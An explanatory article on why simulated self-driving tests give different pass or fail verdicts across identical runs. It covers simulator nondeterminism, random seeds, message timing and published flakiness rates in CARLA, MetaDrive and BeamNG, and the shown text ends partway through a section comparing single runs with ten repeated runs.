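# Non-deterministic pass and fail verdicts in simulated driving tests and what they show about reliability

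## What a simulated driving test measures and when its verdict is non-deterministic

A simulated driving test puts self-driving software in control of a virtual car and checks how the car behaves. Developers rely on such tests because a computer can simulate a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars thousands of times without hurting anyone. The same software often gets different results in the same situation, contrary to the usual, mostly unstated assumption that the result will be the same every time.

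*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) describes a test in which a simulated car approaches a bicycle ahead of it. Pylot, which combines several neural networks with a conventional controller, drives the car. The researchers ran the test repeatedly with the same software and the same opening scene. In one run the car got close to the bicycle but missed it, and in another it hit the bicycle. Each run looks realistic on its own, so an engineer who had watched only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

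In a second example from the same work, a car controlled by the simulator's built-in autopilot drove normally in one run, but in another run of the same test it left the road, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building.

### From scenario to verdict

A few terms first. The driving system is the software under test, which turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. The simulated car under its control is the ego vehicle. A scenario is the complete specification of the test: map, route, weather, and the other road users with their starting positions, speeds and behaviour. One execution of a scenario from start to finish is a run, and a rerun repeats it with nothing changed. (Usage varies. Amini, Naseri and Nejati call the specification a "test input" and keep "scenario" for the events that follow from it.)

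*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, describes a run as a loop. The simulator computes what the car's sensors would register, such as a camera image, and the driving system responds with a command. The simulator applies the command to the car, moves the virtual world forward by a small time step, such as 0.05 seconds, and computes the next sensor data. The loop continues until the car reaches its destination or time runs out. This produces a record of alternating observations and actions, called a trace. A checking rule then turns the trace into a pass or fail verdict for each requirement.

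Engineers call this loop closed because every command affects what the sensors register next. This feedback also lets small differences grow, since a slightly different image can lead to a different command, which puts the car in a different place, where the camera produces another different image. The loop repeats every 0.05 seconds, or 600 times in 30 seconds of driving. Even a one-step delay can matter, because a car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes equally hard but one step later stops about 70 centimetres further on.

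Most of the research on this problem uses one of three simulators. CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) is an open-source simulator of urban driving that runs on Unreal Engine, a video game engine. MetaDrive (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) is a lighter program that assembles roads and traffic automatically and gives up visual realism for speed. BeamNG.tech, the research version of a driving game, uses what its developer, BeamNG, calls a soft-body physics engine, which models vehicles as deformable objects.

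In CARLA, the simulator is separate from the program that controls the test. By default, the simulator runs as fast as it can and handles requests whenever they arrive. CARLA's *Foundations* documentation page advises developers to use synchronous mode when testing a driving system. The simulator then waits for a signal before each step, so a slow driving system does not miss part of the drive.

A simulated driving test records measurements, and testers must decide which values count as failure. Amini, Naseri and Nejati checked four requirements: the car should keep to its lane, keep clear of other vehicles, keep clear of sidewalks and static objects, and reach its destination. For the second, they measured the smallest distance between the car and any other vehicle during the run and recorded a collision if it fell to half a metre. A car that stops 40 centimetres from another vehicle therefore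 counts as having collided, while one that stops 60 centimetres away passes, as does one that never comes within ten metres. For arrival, the car had to get within one metre of the destination. The same run can pass on one requirement and fail on another.

Benchmarks often condense a run into a single number as well. The best known is CARLA's driving score: the percentage of the route that the car completed, multiplied by a penalty factor between 0 and 1 for infractions. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its routes. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplies the score by a fixed factor, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* has a different formula:

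penalty factor = 1 / (1 + sum of c × n)

Here n is the number of infractions of one type and c is the weight of that type, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle scores 60 under the old rule and about 59 under the new one. With two collisions, the scores are 36 and about 42. The CARLA team changed the rule in March 2025 because participants had found that they could score higher by stopping partway than by driving on and risking more penalties. The team advises against comparing scores from the two versions.

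The score is sensitive to single events. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares three runs that each cover 90% of a route, with zero, one and two red-light violations. Under the multiplied penalty, they score 90, 63 and 44.1. Partly for this reason, the benchmark replaces long routes with 220 short ones of about 150 metres, each with one difficult event. It also reports a success rate, the share of routes on which the car arrives in time without any infraction.

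### Soft and hard flakiness

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The verdict of a driving test is based on a measurement that can also vary, so Amini and colleagues define two notions. Let f₁, …, fₙ be the values measured in n runs of one scenario, for example the smallest distance to another car, and let t be the threshold.

- Soft flakiness is the spread of the measurement: max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ).
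- Hard flakiness is present if at least one run has f > t and at least one has f ≤ t.

Soft flakiness is thus a quantity, while hard flakiness is either present or absent. Hard flakiness implies soft flakiness, because a measurement must vary to fall on both sides of the threshold. Soft flakiness can occur without hard flakiness, as in scenario A of this table, which uses invented distances and a threshold of 0.5 metres.

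| Run | Scenario A: smallest distance | Verdict | Scenario B: smallest distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 m | pass | 0.62 m | pass |
| 2 | 2.30 m | pass | 0.48 m | fail |
| 3 | 1.60 m | pass | 0.55 m | pass |
| 4 | 2.10 m | pass | 0.71 m | pass |
| 5 | 1.80 m | pass | 0.44 m | fail |
| Soft flakiness | 0.70 m | | 0.27 m | |
| Hard flakiness | no | | yes | |

The distances in scenario A vary more than twice as much as those in scenario B, but A's verdict never changes because its distances all fall on the same side of the threshold. Raising the threshold to two metres would make A flaky and B fail every time. Hard flakiness therefore depends on the scenario, the driving system and the checking rule as well as the simulator.

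Both measures also depend on the number of runs, because further runs can reveal a change of verdict but can't undo one. "Not flaky" therefore means only that the verdict did not change in n runs, and Amini and colleagues chose n = 10.

Osikowicz and colleagues treat two runs as the same behaviour only if the number of violations matches for every requirement, and they call a scenario flaky if ten runs show more than one behaviour. If three runs have no red-light violations, four have one and three have two, the scenario has shown three behaviours. A scenario in which the car crashes once in some runs and twice in the rest is therefore flaky, even though the verdict is "fail" every time. They found 43.6% of CARLA scenarios flaky by this definition, so the figure is not directly comparable with a count of changed verdicts.

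### Four meanings of "repeatable"

Whether a driving test is repeatable can mean at least four things, and people mix them up easily.

A simulator is deterministic in the strict sense if the same history of states and actions always produces the same result. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2022), in *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, tested this by tracking the positions of cars and pedestrians over repeated CARLA runs. Under some conditions they found deviations from the average path of up to 59 centimetres, where they consider one centimetre acceptable for this kind of urban test. A deviation of 59 centimetres is more than the entire safety margin in a half-metre collision rule. CARLA's recorder can reproduce an earlier run faithfully, but it can't be used to test determinism because it moves the cars along stored positions instead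 of computing the run again.

Requiring a test to repeat its verdict is a weaker demand than requiring it to repeat its trace. As Osikowicz and colleagues point out, if the ego vehicle takes two slightly different paths through a junction and runs the red light on both, the verdict is the same even though the traces differ. That may be good enough for an engineer who only needs to know whether the car obeys the light.

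A perfectly deterministic simulator gives the same verdict every time it runs the same scenario, so ten identical passes are one observation copied ten times. They don't show whether the verdict would hold in a slightly different scenario, such as one where the bicycle starts ten centimetres further to the left, and they make that question easier to overlook. Answering it requires changing the scenario. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) does so with an obstacle course in CARLA, which each driving system faces at twelve widths and with three versions of the surrounding traffic.

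Chance and colleagues separate precision, how closely repeated runs agree, from accuracy, how closely their average agrees with a reference such as the real world. A repeatable verdict may therefore not hold on the road. For example, a simulator with the wrong tyre friction can return the same wrong verdict every time. Better repeatability would make that error easier to reproduce but would not reduce it.

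### Intended and unintended randomness

Developers add some of the variation on purpose. Osikowicz and colleagues mention a virtual lidar (laser scanner) that occasionally drops weak measurement points to imitate real-world disturbances. They also mention simulated drivers that pick their actions from a probability distribution, because human drivers are not fully predictable. In CARLA, background cars choose their direction at junctions at random, according to *Traffic Manager*, the documentation for the module that steers them.

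Such choices come from a pseudo-random generator, which turns a starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so an engineer can, at least in principle, control this intended randomness by keeping the seed to request the same traffic again or changing it to get new traffic.

No setting controls unintended variation, which can come from a bug or from a game engine that runs several tasks in parallel and does not always finish them in the same order. Amini and colleagues fixed CARLA's traffic seed, the timing of the traffic lights and the types of the other vehicles, and ran the simulator in synchronous mode, but verdicts still changed.

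Randomness can also come from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) compares two cases outside road traffic. In the first, the simulator is deterministic, but the elevator control software under test assigns elevators with a genetic algorithm, which searches by making random changes. In the second, a small wheeled robot behaves differently from run to run because of the physics engine, image processing, and varying computing times and communication delays. The elevator software will also behave randomly in a real building. The robot's case is less clear, because the physics engine exists only in the test, but computing times and communication delays would vary on the real machine too. Amini and colleagues found no randomness in the neural networks of Pylot and Transfuser, the driving systems in their study that use them. They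 suspect that the variation comes from the simulator and its timing with the driving system.

### Seven passes in ten

Suppose a test passes seven times in ten. What has an engineer learned about the driving system?

*Beyond Infraction Scores* describes each run as "only one sample of the outcome". If so, the three failures are data like the seven passes. This is a more useful starting point than treating the test as defective and its results as meaningless. Amini and colleagues cite earlier work on driving tests that discarded flaky tests, and other work that removed traffic lights from the scenarios to get steadier results. A driving system that kept two metres from the bicycle would pass despite half a metre of noise, so discarding the test would hide how little room the car leaves.

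But the seven passes can't be interpreted without knowing what varied between runs. If the engineer used ten different seeds, the car faced ten different traffic situations and failed in three, which may fairly describe its skill. If the engineer used one seed throughout and the driving system has no randomness, the failures come from unintended variation, and they show that the car's safety margin in this scenario is smaller than the simulator's noise. They don't show whether a real road would produce disturbances of that size.

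A 70% success rate on a benchmark does not necessarily mean that a driving system has a 70% chance of passing each route. On a benchmark of 220 routes with one run each, a system that always passes 154 routes and always fails the other 66 scores 70%. A system with a 70% chance of passing each route can be expected to score about the same, so running each route once is not enough to distinguish them. Developers of the first system can look up and fix the 66 specific situations in which it fails, whereas the second could fail on any route.

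## Where differences between runs come from and what a random seed fixes

To interpret seven passes in ten runs, an engineer has to find out what differed between the runs. *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing* (2021) compares repeated runs of one junction scenario in CARLA and in CarMaker, a commercial simulator. It names three places to look for the cause when results differ: the driving software, the physics model, and the connection between the programs.

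### Causes in the simulator

Runs can differ before the ego vehicle has moved. CARLA cannot place a pedestrian on a spot where someone is already standing. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) explains that if one pedestrian walks onto another's starting point before the second is placed, the second never appears. The run then has fewer pedestrians than the scenario specifies. CARLA does not record how many it placed, so the tester may never notice.

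Background traffic can also depend on the order in which the program handles the cars. If two cars are heading for the same gap, the one the program processes first may get it. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of several simultaneous operations finishes first. CARLA's changelog lists a Traffic Manager option that avoids such races by sorting vehicles by ID number.

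The game engine runs many threads, which are sequences of instructions that a processor works through side by side. The operating system switches between them depending on what else the computer is doing. The order in which they run can change the result of an addition, because floating-point addition is not associative. Computers store most decimal fractions with a tiny rounding error, so in standard double precision (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

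Rounding makes runs differ only when something else, such as thread timing, changes the order in which the program adds numbers. If the order stays the same, the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding error every time. Chance and colleagues call the common belief that rounding itself causes the variation a misconception. A difference in the sixteenth decimal place is harmless in itself, but the feedback between car and simulator can enlarge it.

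Runs can also differ because the simulation depends on wall-clock time. Many games set the length of the next physics step to the time the computer needed for the previous frame. This keeps the game smooth, but a busy computer takes longer steps and calculates a slightly different path. CARLA users can avoid this by using synchronous mode with a fixed step. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* adds that the Traffic Manager must also run in synchronous mode, and that only one program should send the signal for the next step, because the simulator treats every signal as if it came from the same program.

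*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) reports that CARLA can give the driving system different sensor data even when the virtual world is in the same state. The researchers therefore ran each test case five times and counted how often each verdict occurred.

Finally, in a collision, a slight difference in angle can send a car off in another direction. While cars drive normally, the physics engine calculates fairly smooth motion, but when they collide it has to work out within a few steps where two bodies touch and how hard they push against each other.

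### How far the paths deviated

The early study by Chance and colleagues shows how much some of these causes matter. The researchers ran six tests at a T-junction in CARLA 1,000 times each, in synchronous mode with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds. The cars followed fixed lists of points on the road. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the repeats at every moment, and reported the largest value in each test. Because these figures are standard deviations, individual runs could stray further than that from the average path.

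| Road users | Without a collision | With a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 3 cm | 31 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian | 7 cm | 59 cm |
| Two pedestrians | practically zero | practically zero |

These are the worst values across all levels of computer load. To vary the load, the researchers ran other programs alongside the simulator, raising processor and graphics card use to as much as 95%. In the tests with cars but no collision, the deviation exceeded one centimetre only at loads above 75%. In the tests with a collision, it exceeded one centimetre at every load, but at loads up to 75% only after the impact.

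In the test where a car hit a pedestrian, the disturbance also spread to a second car, which was not involved in the collision but began to deviate about five seconds later. A tester who lets the simulation continue after a crash can therefore get varying results even for uninvolved vehicles.

Chance and colleagues suspected that thread scheduling caused the variation, and tested this. Giving the simulator priority over other programs clearly reduced the variation at 75% load, but did not remove it. Tying the simulator and the test script to single processor cores gave only a 2% improvement. In an earlier trial, none of the Unreal Engine settings they tried, including one for "enhanced determinism", helped significantly. Scheduling therefore explains part of the variation, at least on their computer, but probably not all of it.

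Since they could not make the simulator deterministic, they proposed a method for finding the conditions under which it is precise enough:

1. Choose a tolerance that suits the test. For their junction, one metre would have been too coarse to tell a collision from a near miss, and a trillionth of a metre would have raised false alarms, so they chose one centimetre.
2. Fix the seeds, the time step and the software version, then vary one suspected cause at a time, including the load on the computer.
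3. Repeat each test, increasing the number of runs tenfold at a time until the largest deviation is unlikely to grow beyond the tolerance.
4. Compare the largest deviation with the tolerance, and restrict testing to the conditions that meet it.

On their computer, this meant keeping the load at or below 75% and ignoring everything after a collision. The largest remaining deviation was 0.98 centimetres, just within the tolerance.

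They used the largest deviation instead of the average because, in a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, while three deviated by about ten centimetres. At that rate, an engineer who repeats the test 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation.

The study included no driving system that could react to small differences and enlarge them, and it used an old version of CARLA, 0.9.6. With version 0.9.11, CARLA (2020) introduced a fully deterministic mode for the Traffic Manager and made the animation of falling pedestrians deterministic by default. In the announcement, CARLA did not promise the same for vehicles after a crash, and the same-seed experiment below shows that runs still varied after contact in 2026.

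### Causes in the driving system

A driving system often consists of several programs that run at their own pace and send each other messages. One may estimate the car's position while another calculates the steering. If a message arrives a few milliseconds late, the receiving program uses the previous message, so the steering may respond to where the car was a moment ago.

Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity*, observed this kind of variation with the software of an autonomous race car from the Technical University of Munich. They simulated a lap of the Monza circuit, replaying the target path from a real lap so that the controller had the same line to follow each time. The simulation used no game engine and included no other traffic. They ran the same simulation 30 times with artificial sensor noise and 30 times without it. The car's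 largest sideways distance from the target line varied between runs in both sets.

The researchers give two main reasons for the differences between runs. The programs communicate through ROS 2, a common framework for robot software, and run asynchronously, so variations in computing time affect the result. The controller also uses a non-deterministic solver, which repeatedly searches for the best steering and acceleration. Such a solver improves its answer in steps, and if it uses elapsed time to decide when to stop or adjust its settings, it can produce slightly different answers to the same problem.

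Removing the sensor noise reduced the standard deviation by a factor of 2.8. The noise was therefore the largest source of variation, but about an eighth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) remained without it. Fixing the random seed for the noise would not have affected that remainder.

Some driving models produce different outputs from run to run by design. They either calculate a probability for each possible action and draw one at random, or start from random noise and refine it into a path, as diffusion models do. This variation is easier to study in a simulator that adds none of its own.

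*Beyond Infraction Scores* includes such a case, a warehouse robot in NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim. The researchers audited their set-up and found it bit-exact, meaning that the simulation repeats itself down to the last binary digit. They ran the robot five times at each gap between obstacles. Since the simulation itself didn't vary, any difference between the five runs came from the robot's navigation model. The researchers used only one simulator version and one type of graphics card.

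In one set of tests, the robot had to pass between stacks of cartons. At the seven gaps that were wide enough, it got through cleanly in 11 of 35 runs. Each gap was run five times and 11 is not a multiple of five, so the robot must have both succeeded and failed at one or more of the gaps. In a CARLA test, the simulator could have caused such a result. Here the variation came from the robot drawing its actions at random, so it would persist in a real warehouse as long as the robot kept doing that.

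### A deterministic planner with changing inputs

Message timing can change a verdict even if the part of the software that makes driving decisions is deterministic. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's planning module calculates the car's path for the next few seconds, and it always produces the same path from the same input. The developers of Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, confirmed this for their planners.

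But the planner's input depends on timing. Other modules publish the car's position, the state of the traffic lights and the predicted movements of other road users, each at its own rate. When a trigger message arrives, the planner takes the latest message of each type and calculates a path from this set, which the researchers call a frame. A small delay can pair an older position with a newer prediction. The planner then calculates a path from slightly different data, and that path changes what the next frame contains.

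In one scenario, a parked vehicle blocked the ego vehicle's lane, and another car was waiting at a red light. The ego vehicle drove around the parked vehicle in every run. In 16 of 20 runs, it then stopped well behind the waiting car and avoided a collision. In the failing runs, it planned to pull up alongside the waiting car, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and cut across the other car's path. The ego vehicle decided whether to follow or pull alongside at about the same place and time in the passing and failing runs.

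The researchers then took 6,158 scenarios generated by eight programs that search for dangerous situations, and ran each one ten times. In the first run, 658 scenarios ended in a collision. Each of the nine reruns reproduced between 564 and 598 of these collisions, but only 471 occurred every time. In total, the collision outcome changed in 187 scenarios, or 3% of all scenarios and 28% of the initial collisions. The second percentage is more relevant to someone trying to reproduce a crash.

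Rerunning the whole scenario is therefore an unreliable way to find the fault behind a crash. DeFT instead recovers what the planner received in the failing run:

1. It records the messages that the modules exchange during the run.
2. For each path that the planner produced, it estimates when the planner assembled its frame. This must have happened between the trigger message and the publication of the path.
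3. It selects one message of each type from before that moment. Newer messages are more likely choices, but delays mean that the planner may have used an older one. It never selects a message older than the one in the previous frame.
4. It feeds the reconstructed frames to the planner alone, in their original order, and checks whether the planner produces the original paths.

Recording inside the planner would be simpler but would disturb the timing. When the researchers tried it, each planning cycle took 50 milliseconds (23%) longer. DeFT instead reads only the messages that the modules already exchange and does the reconstruction after the run.

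The isolated planner exactly reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 planned paths (97%), while rerunning the whole scenario reproduced an average of 1,116 (0.5%). For all 658 collisions, the module tests reproduced the faulty path every time, within a small tolerance. They took 44% to 78% less time to reproduce a failure than repeated runs of the full scenario. In a smaller check with Autoware, the planned paths again varied between full runs, while the module tests gave the same output each time.

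This is strong evidence that the verdicts changed because the planner's inputs changed, not because the planner behaved randomly. It does not show whether the inputs changed because messages arrived late or because their content differed for another reason, such as a car already being in a slightly different position.

A module test also covers less than a driving test, because it checks only whether the planner still chooses the path that would lead to the crash and does not simulate the crash again. If developers change the planner and it chooses a different path that also ends in a collision, the test passes. The test also does not measure how often the dangerous frame occurs. A fault that appears in one run out of 20 produces a module test that fails every time, which is useful for repairing the software but not for estimating its failure probability.

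### What each seed controls

An experiment can involve several random seeds, and "we fixed the seed" may refer to any of them.

| Seed | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Scenario generation | Which scenarios the test set contains, such as the starting positions of cars and the weather |
| Traffic | The random choices of background road users during a run |
| Sensor noise | The artificial disturbances in the virtual sensors |
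| Action sampling | Which action or path a driving model draws from its distribution |
| Model training | The random starting values of a neural network and the order of its training examples |

CARLA has separate settings for traffic and sensor noise, so fixing one does not fix the other. Changing the seed for model training, by contrast, produces a different driving system. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the researchers trained each version of their model with three seeds and evaluated every trained model nine times. The nine evaluations show how much one model's score varies. Differences between the three trained models show how much the result depends on chance in training, which matters when comparing models.

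A seed fixes only the sequence of numbers that a random generator returns. In CARLA, the source file *RandomGenerator.h* supplies random numbers for traffic. It uses the seed to start a standard generator that returns numbers between 0 and 100, and it does not refer to the clock, the order of threads or the position of any car. The rest of the program determines which component uses each number and when.

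A seed can't control thread order or message timing because neither is drawn from the simulator's random generator. The operating system chooses which thread to run next without using that generator, and a message can arrive late because the processor was busy.

The order in which threads run can change the effect of random draws even when the seed fixes the numbers. Suppose two background cars share a generator whose next two numbers are 12 and 81, and a car changes lane if it draws a number below 20. The car whose thread draws first gets the 12 and changes lane, so the same seed can produce different traffic depending on which thread that is.

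When a simulation uses a single random number generator, one extra draw for a new car shifts every number after it. Separate generators reduce this problem. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, uses several so that different parts of the simulation do not affect each other's draws, according to SUMO's *Randomness*.

### Fixing every seed

CARLA's Traffic Manager tutorial sets a seed "so behaviour can be repeated if necessary". Many people conclude that fixing all the seeds makes a test repeatable, which is true if every difference between runs comes from seeded draws and the program always makes those draws in the same order. SUMO is deterministic by default because it always starts with the same seed. In the audited Isaac Sim set-up, seeding the robot's action sampling should in principle be enough to make runs repeatable.

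In CARLA, fixing the traffic seed does not guarantee the same outcome. *Beyond Infraction Scores* reports five runs of one scenario variant with the same traffic seed, two of them started with byte-identical commands. The runs produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. They matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics diverged.

Since the runs matched up to that point, the collision happened in all five. A test that only checks whether the car hit anything would have failed every time, even though the score varied. The lower score is almost exactly 0.60 times the higher one. CARLA multiplies the score by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle, so one more such collision after the first would explain the gap.

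Physics after contact can't explain every case, though. In the bicycle test by Amini and colleagues, the car hit the bicycle in one run and missed it in another, so the runs must have diverged before any contact with the bicycle. Stopping the simulation at the first collision would have stabilised the driving scores in the same-seed experiment, but not the outcome of the bicycle test.

Even a seed that works perfectly repeats only one of the traffic patterns a scenario allows. SUMO's default seed is 23423, which its documentation calls arbitrary, and the traffic it produces is no more typical than the traffic from any other seed. Suppose a car would crash in 30% of the traffic patterns a scenario allows. In a deterministic simulator with one fixed seed, the car would either pass every time or crash every time, so even a thousand reruns would not reveal the 30% crash rate. Running the scenario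 with ten different seeds would give a 97% chance of seeing at least one crash.

A fixed seed is still useful for debugging, because an engineer can change the software and test it with the same initial random draws. But a developer who adjusts the software until it passes with seed 23423 may have made it work only in that one traffic situation. And if a change makes the car brake earlier, the cars behind it react differently, so the same seed may no longer produce the same traffic.

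A tester needs several seeds and several reruns of each to find out how much of the variation comes from the traffic and how much from the simulator. *Beyond Infraction Scores* mostly uses three seeds per variant in CARLA and treats every run as an independent draw, which is simpler but mixes the two sources. Ten seeds with five reruns each would separate them, because differences among reruns of the same seed can't come from the seed. If the car fails all five reruns of a seed, that suggests it can't handle that traffic situation.

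## How often the verdict changes when a test is repeated

Depending on the experiment, between none and about three quarters of simulated driving tests change verdict within ten runs. Most of the evidence comes from two research groups, in Sheffield and Ottawa, that ran large sets of scenarios ten times each.

### Ten runs of 220 scenarios

Osikowicz and colleagues at Sheffield ran TransFuser++ ten times on each of Bench2Drive's 220 scenarios in CARLA. TransFuser++, which came second in CARLA's 2024 driving challenge, is a neural network that turns data from a front camera, a lidar and a speedometer directly into steering, throttle and braking. After each run, the researchers counted infractions of each type, such as hitting a vehicle, running a red light or driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic.

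In 96 scenarios (43.6%), the counts varied across the ten runs. Of these, 50 produced two different sets of counts and 46 produced three or more. The most variable scenario produced eight.

In MetaDrive, the same researchers had a small neural network that comes with the simulator drive 1,000 automatically generated scenarios ten times each. Only three were flaky. In one of them, the car finished some runs in the middle lane without an infraction, but in others it moved to the right lane and hit the sidewalk.

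These results don't show how much of the difference comes from the simulator, because the driving system, the scenarios and the requirements also differed. The researchers say they did not set out to compare the two programs.

### When the runs diverged

Osikowicz and colleagues also compared the traces of repeated runs. At each time step they rated the similarity of the two observations, and of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then multiplied all the ratings up to that point:

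similarity of two traces = s₁ × s₂ × … × s₂ₙ

Here n is the number of steps, each with one observation and one action. The average similarity fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds in CARLA but was still 95.4% after 120 seconds in MetaDrive.

The CARLA figure is a product of many factors, so two runs can look nearly the same at every moment and still score below 10%. Twelve seconds at 20 steps per second give 480 factors, and if each is 0.995, the product is 0.09.

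The point where two traces first differ is more informative. Each trace alternates between observations and actions, starting with an observation, so odd-numbered elements are observations and even-numbered elements are actions. One summary in the paper swaps the two, but the rest of its analysis follows this order. If an observation differs first, the driving system has behaved identically up to then and the difference comes from the simulator. If an action differs first, the driving system has responded differently to the same data.

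In CARLA, the traces diverged in all 220 scenarios. In 217 of them, the first difference appeared within the first three observations, or about a tenth of a second into the drive. The other three diverged at elements 18, 19 and 23 of the trace, and in one of these the first difference was in the driving system's action. In MetaDrive, the traces diverged in only 71 of 1,500 scenarios. In 58 of those, the first difference was in one of the first two observations, and in nine it was in an action.

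Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that the simulator's scenario setup is the most common cause. The timing of the divergence fits this explanation but doesn't establish the cause. Artificial sensor noise would also change the first observations, and Amini and colleagues noticed that CARLA adds noise to every frame. An early difference may also be harmless, since 124 of the 220 scenarios diverged but still gave the same infraction counts every time.

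### What the 43.6% counts

A change from pass to fail always changes an infraction count, but so does a second collision in a run that has already failed. The 43.6% is therefore an upper limit on the share of scenarios whose verdict changed in these runs. The paper does not report that share separately.

In one of the most variable scenarios, the ego vehicle is driving in the middle lane of a motorway when a car from the right cuts in. In one run, the other car accelerates past the ego vehicle before changing lanes, and the severe collision that follows stops the ego vehicle for good. In another run, the other car is still slightly behind when it changes lanes, so the collision is milder and the ego vehicle recovers. The ego vehicle fails the "no collisions" requirement in both runs but finishes the route only in the second.

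The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each infraction count over the ten runs and averaged it over the 96 flaky scenarios. Driving too slowly varied most, at 0.47, followed by collisions with vehicles, at 0.32. All other infractions stayed below 0.1.

These values can't be converted into a share of changed verdicts. A scenario with no collision in five runs and one collision in the other five has a standard deviation of 0.5. So does a scenario with one collision in five runs and two in the other five, but only the first scenario's verdict changes between runs. Some of the variation may also come from errors in counting collisions, because CARLA 0.9.15, the version used in this study, has a known fault in its collision detection.

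### The earlier figure of 31.3%

A year earlier, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, found 31.3% of CARLA scenarios flaky. They used the same definition and also ran each scenario ten times, but much else in the study differed.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA version | 0.9.10.1 | 0.9.15 |
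| CARLA scenarios | 128 segments of 25 long routes | 220 short routes with one difficult event each |
| Minimum speed checked | no | yes |
| Flaky in CARLA | 40 of 128 (31.3%) | 96 of 220 (43.6%) |
| Three or more different results | 12 | 46 |
| Flaky in MetaDrive | 0 of 200 | 3 of 1,000 |

The increase therefore doesn't show that CARLA has become less repeatable. The minimum speed requirement probably explains part of the increase, since every added requirement gives a scenario another way to be flaky, and this one varied more than any other. The two MetaDrive results are compatible, because if 0.3% of scenarios are flaky, a sample of 200 has a 55% chance of containing none.

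The most variable CARLA scenario of 2025 was flaky only because of how CARLA counts collisions. A bug let the car drive straight through a street barrier in every run, and the driving looked the same each time, but the verdict changed because CARLA recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions.

In another scenario, the driving itself changed between runs. The ego vehicle met a red car at a junction with four stop signs. In one run the ego vehicle got through safely, in another the two cars blocked each other, in a third they collided, and in a fourth the ego vehicle hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. The 31.3% includes both kinds of scenario.

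### Changed verdicts in five test set-ups

The Ottawa group posted the first systematic study of the problem in 2023. Amini and colleagues tested five combinations of simulator, driving system and traffic. They generated 1,000 random scenarios for each combination except the one with Transfuser, where they used 100 because a single run took 12 minutes. They ran each scenario ten times, for a total of 41,000 simulations. They counted hard flakiness, meaning actual changes between pass and fail, separately for each requirement.

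| Set-up | Keeping to the lane | Distance to vehicles | Distance to static objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA with its own autopilot | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA with Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA with Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG with its own autopilot, in traffic | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG with its own autopilot, on an empty road | 0.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

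(These shares follow from the counts in the paper's results table. Its text gives several conflicting ranges.)

The 43.6% covers all requirements together, so these figures can't be compared with it directly. For CARLA's own autopilot, the share of scenarios whose verdict changed on at least one requirement must lie between 16.3%, if the flaky scenarios for different requirements overlap completely, and 32.9%, if they don't overlap at all.

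A rate of zero does not necessarily mean the simulation was stable. Pylot never came too close to a static object and always reached its destination, so those two verdicts could not change.

The measurements behind the verdicts varied much more often than the verdicts did. With CARLA's autopilot, the smallest distance to another vehicle varied noticeably in 65% of scenarios, while the verdict changed in 6.6%. Variation counted as noticeable if the spread over ten runs was more than 5% of the largest spread in any scenario of that set-up.

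### Were the differing runs realistic?

Amini and colleagues checked whether verdicts changed mainly because the simulation occasionally broke down, in which case testers could remove the broken runs. They picked 40 scenarios with noticeably varying measurements, half with CARLA's autopilot and half with Pylot. Two of the researchers watched recordings of all ten runs of each scenario and found visible differences between runs in all 40 scenarios.

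- In one scenario, a run contained something physically impossible: the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground.
- In 11 scenarios, a vehicle behaved erratically. In eight of these, the ego vehicle suddenly started turning around itself. All 11 involved CARLA's autopilot.
- In 28 scenarios, each run looked normal on its own. For example, the car sometimes failed to move off when the light turned green. In nine scenarios, it hit another vehicle in some runs and not in others.

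Amini and colleagues recommend discarding only the physically impossible runs, because the others may point to real faults in the driving system. Removing those runs would therefore leave most of the variation in verdicts.

The researchers selected the 40 scenarios because their measurements varied, so some may never have changed their verdict, and one in 40 is not an estimate of how often CARLA's physics fails. A run that looks normal can also be much rarer on a real road than in the simulator.

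### One run against ten

Researchers often compare test methods by how many failures each one finds. To see how much flakiness affects these counts, Amini and colleagues ran two searches for failures, each with 20 batches of 50 random scenarios. In one search they ran each scenario once, and in the other they ran each scenario ten times and kept only the worst result.

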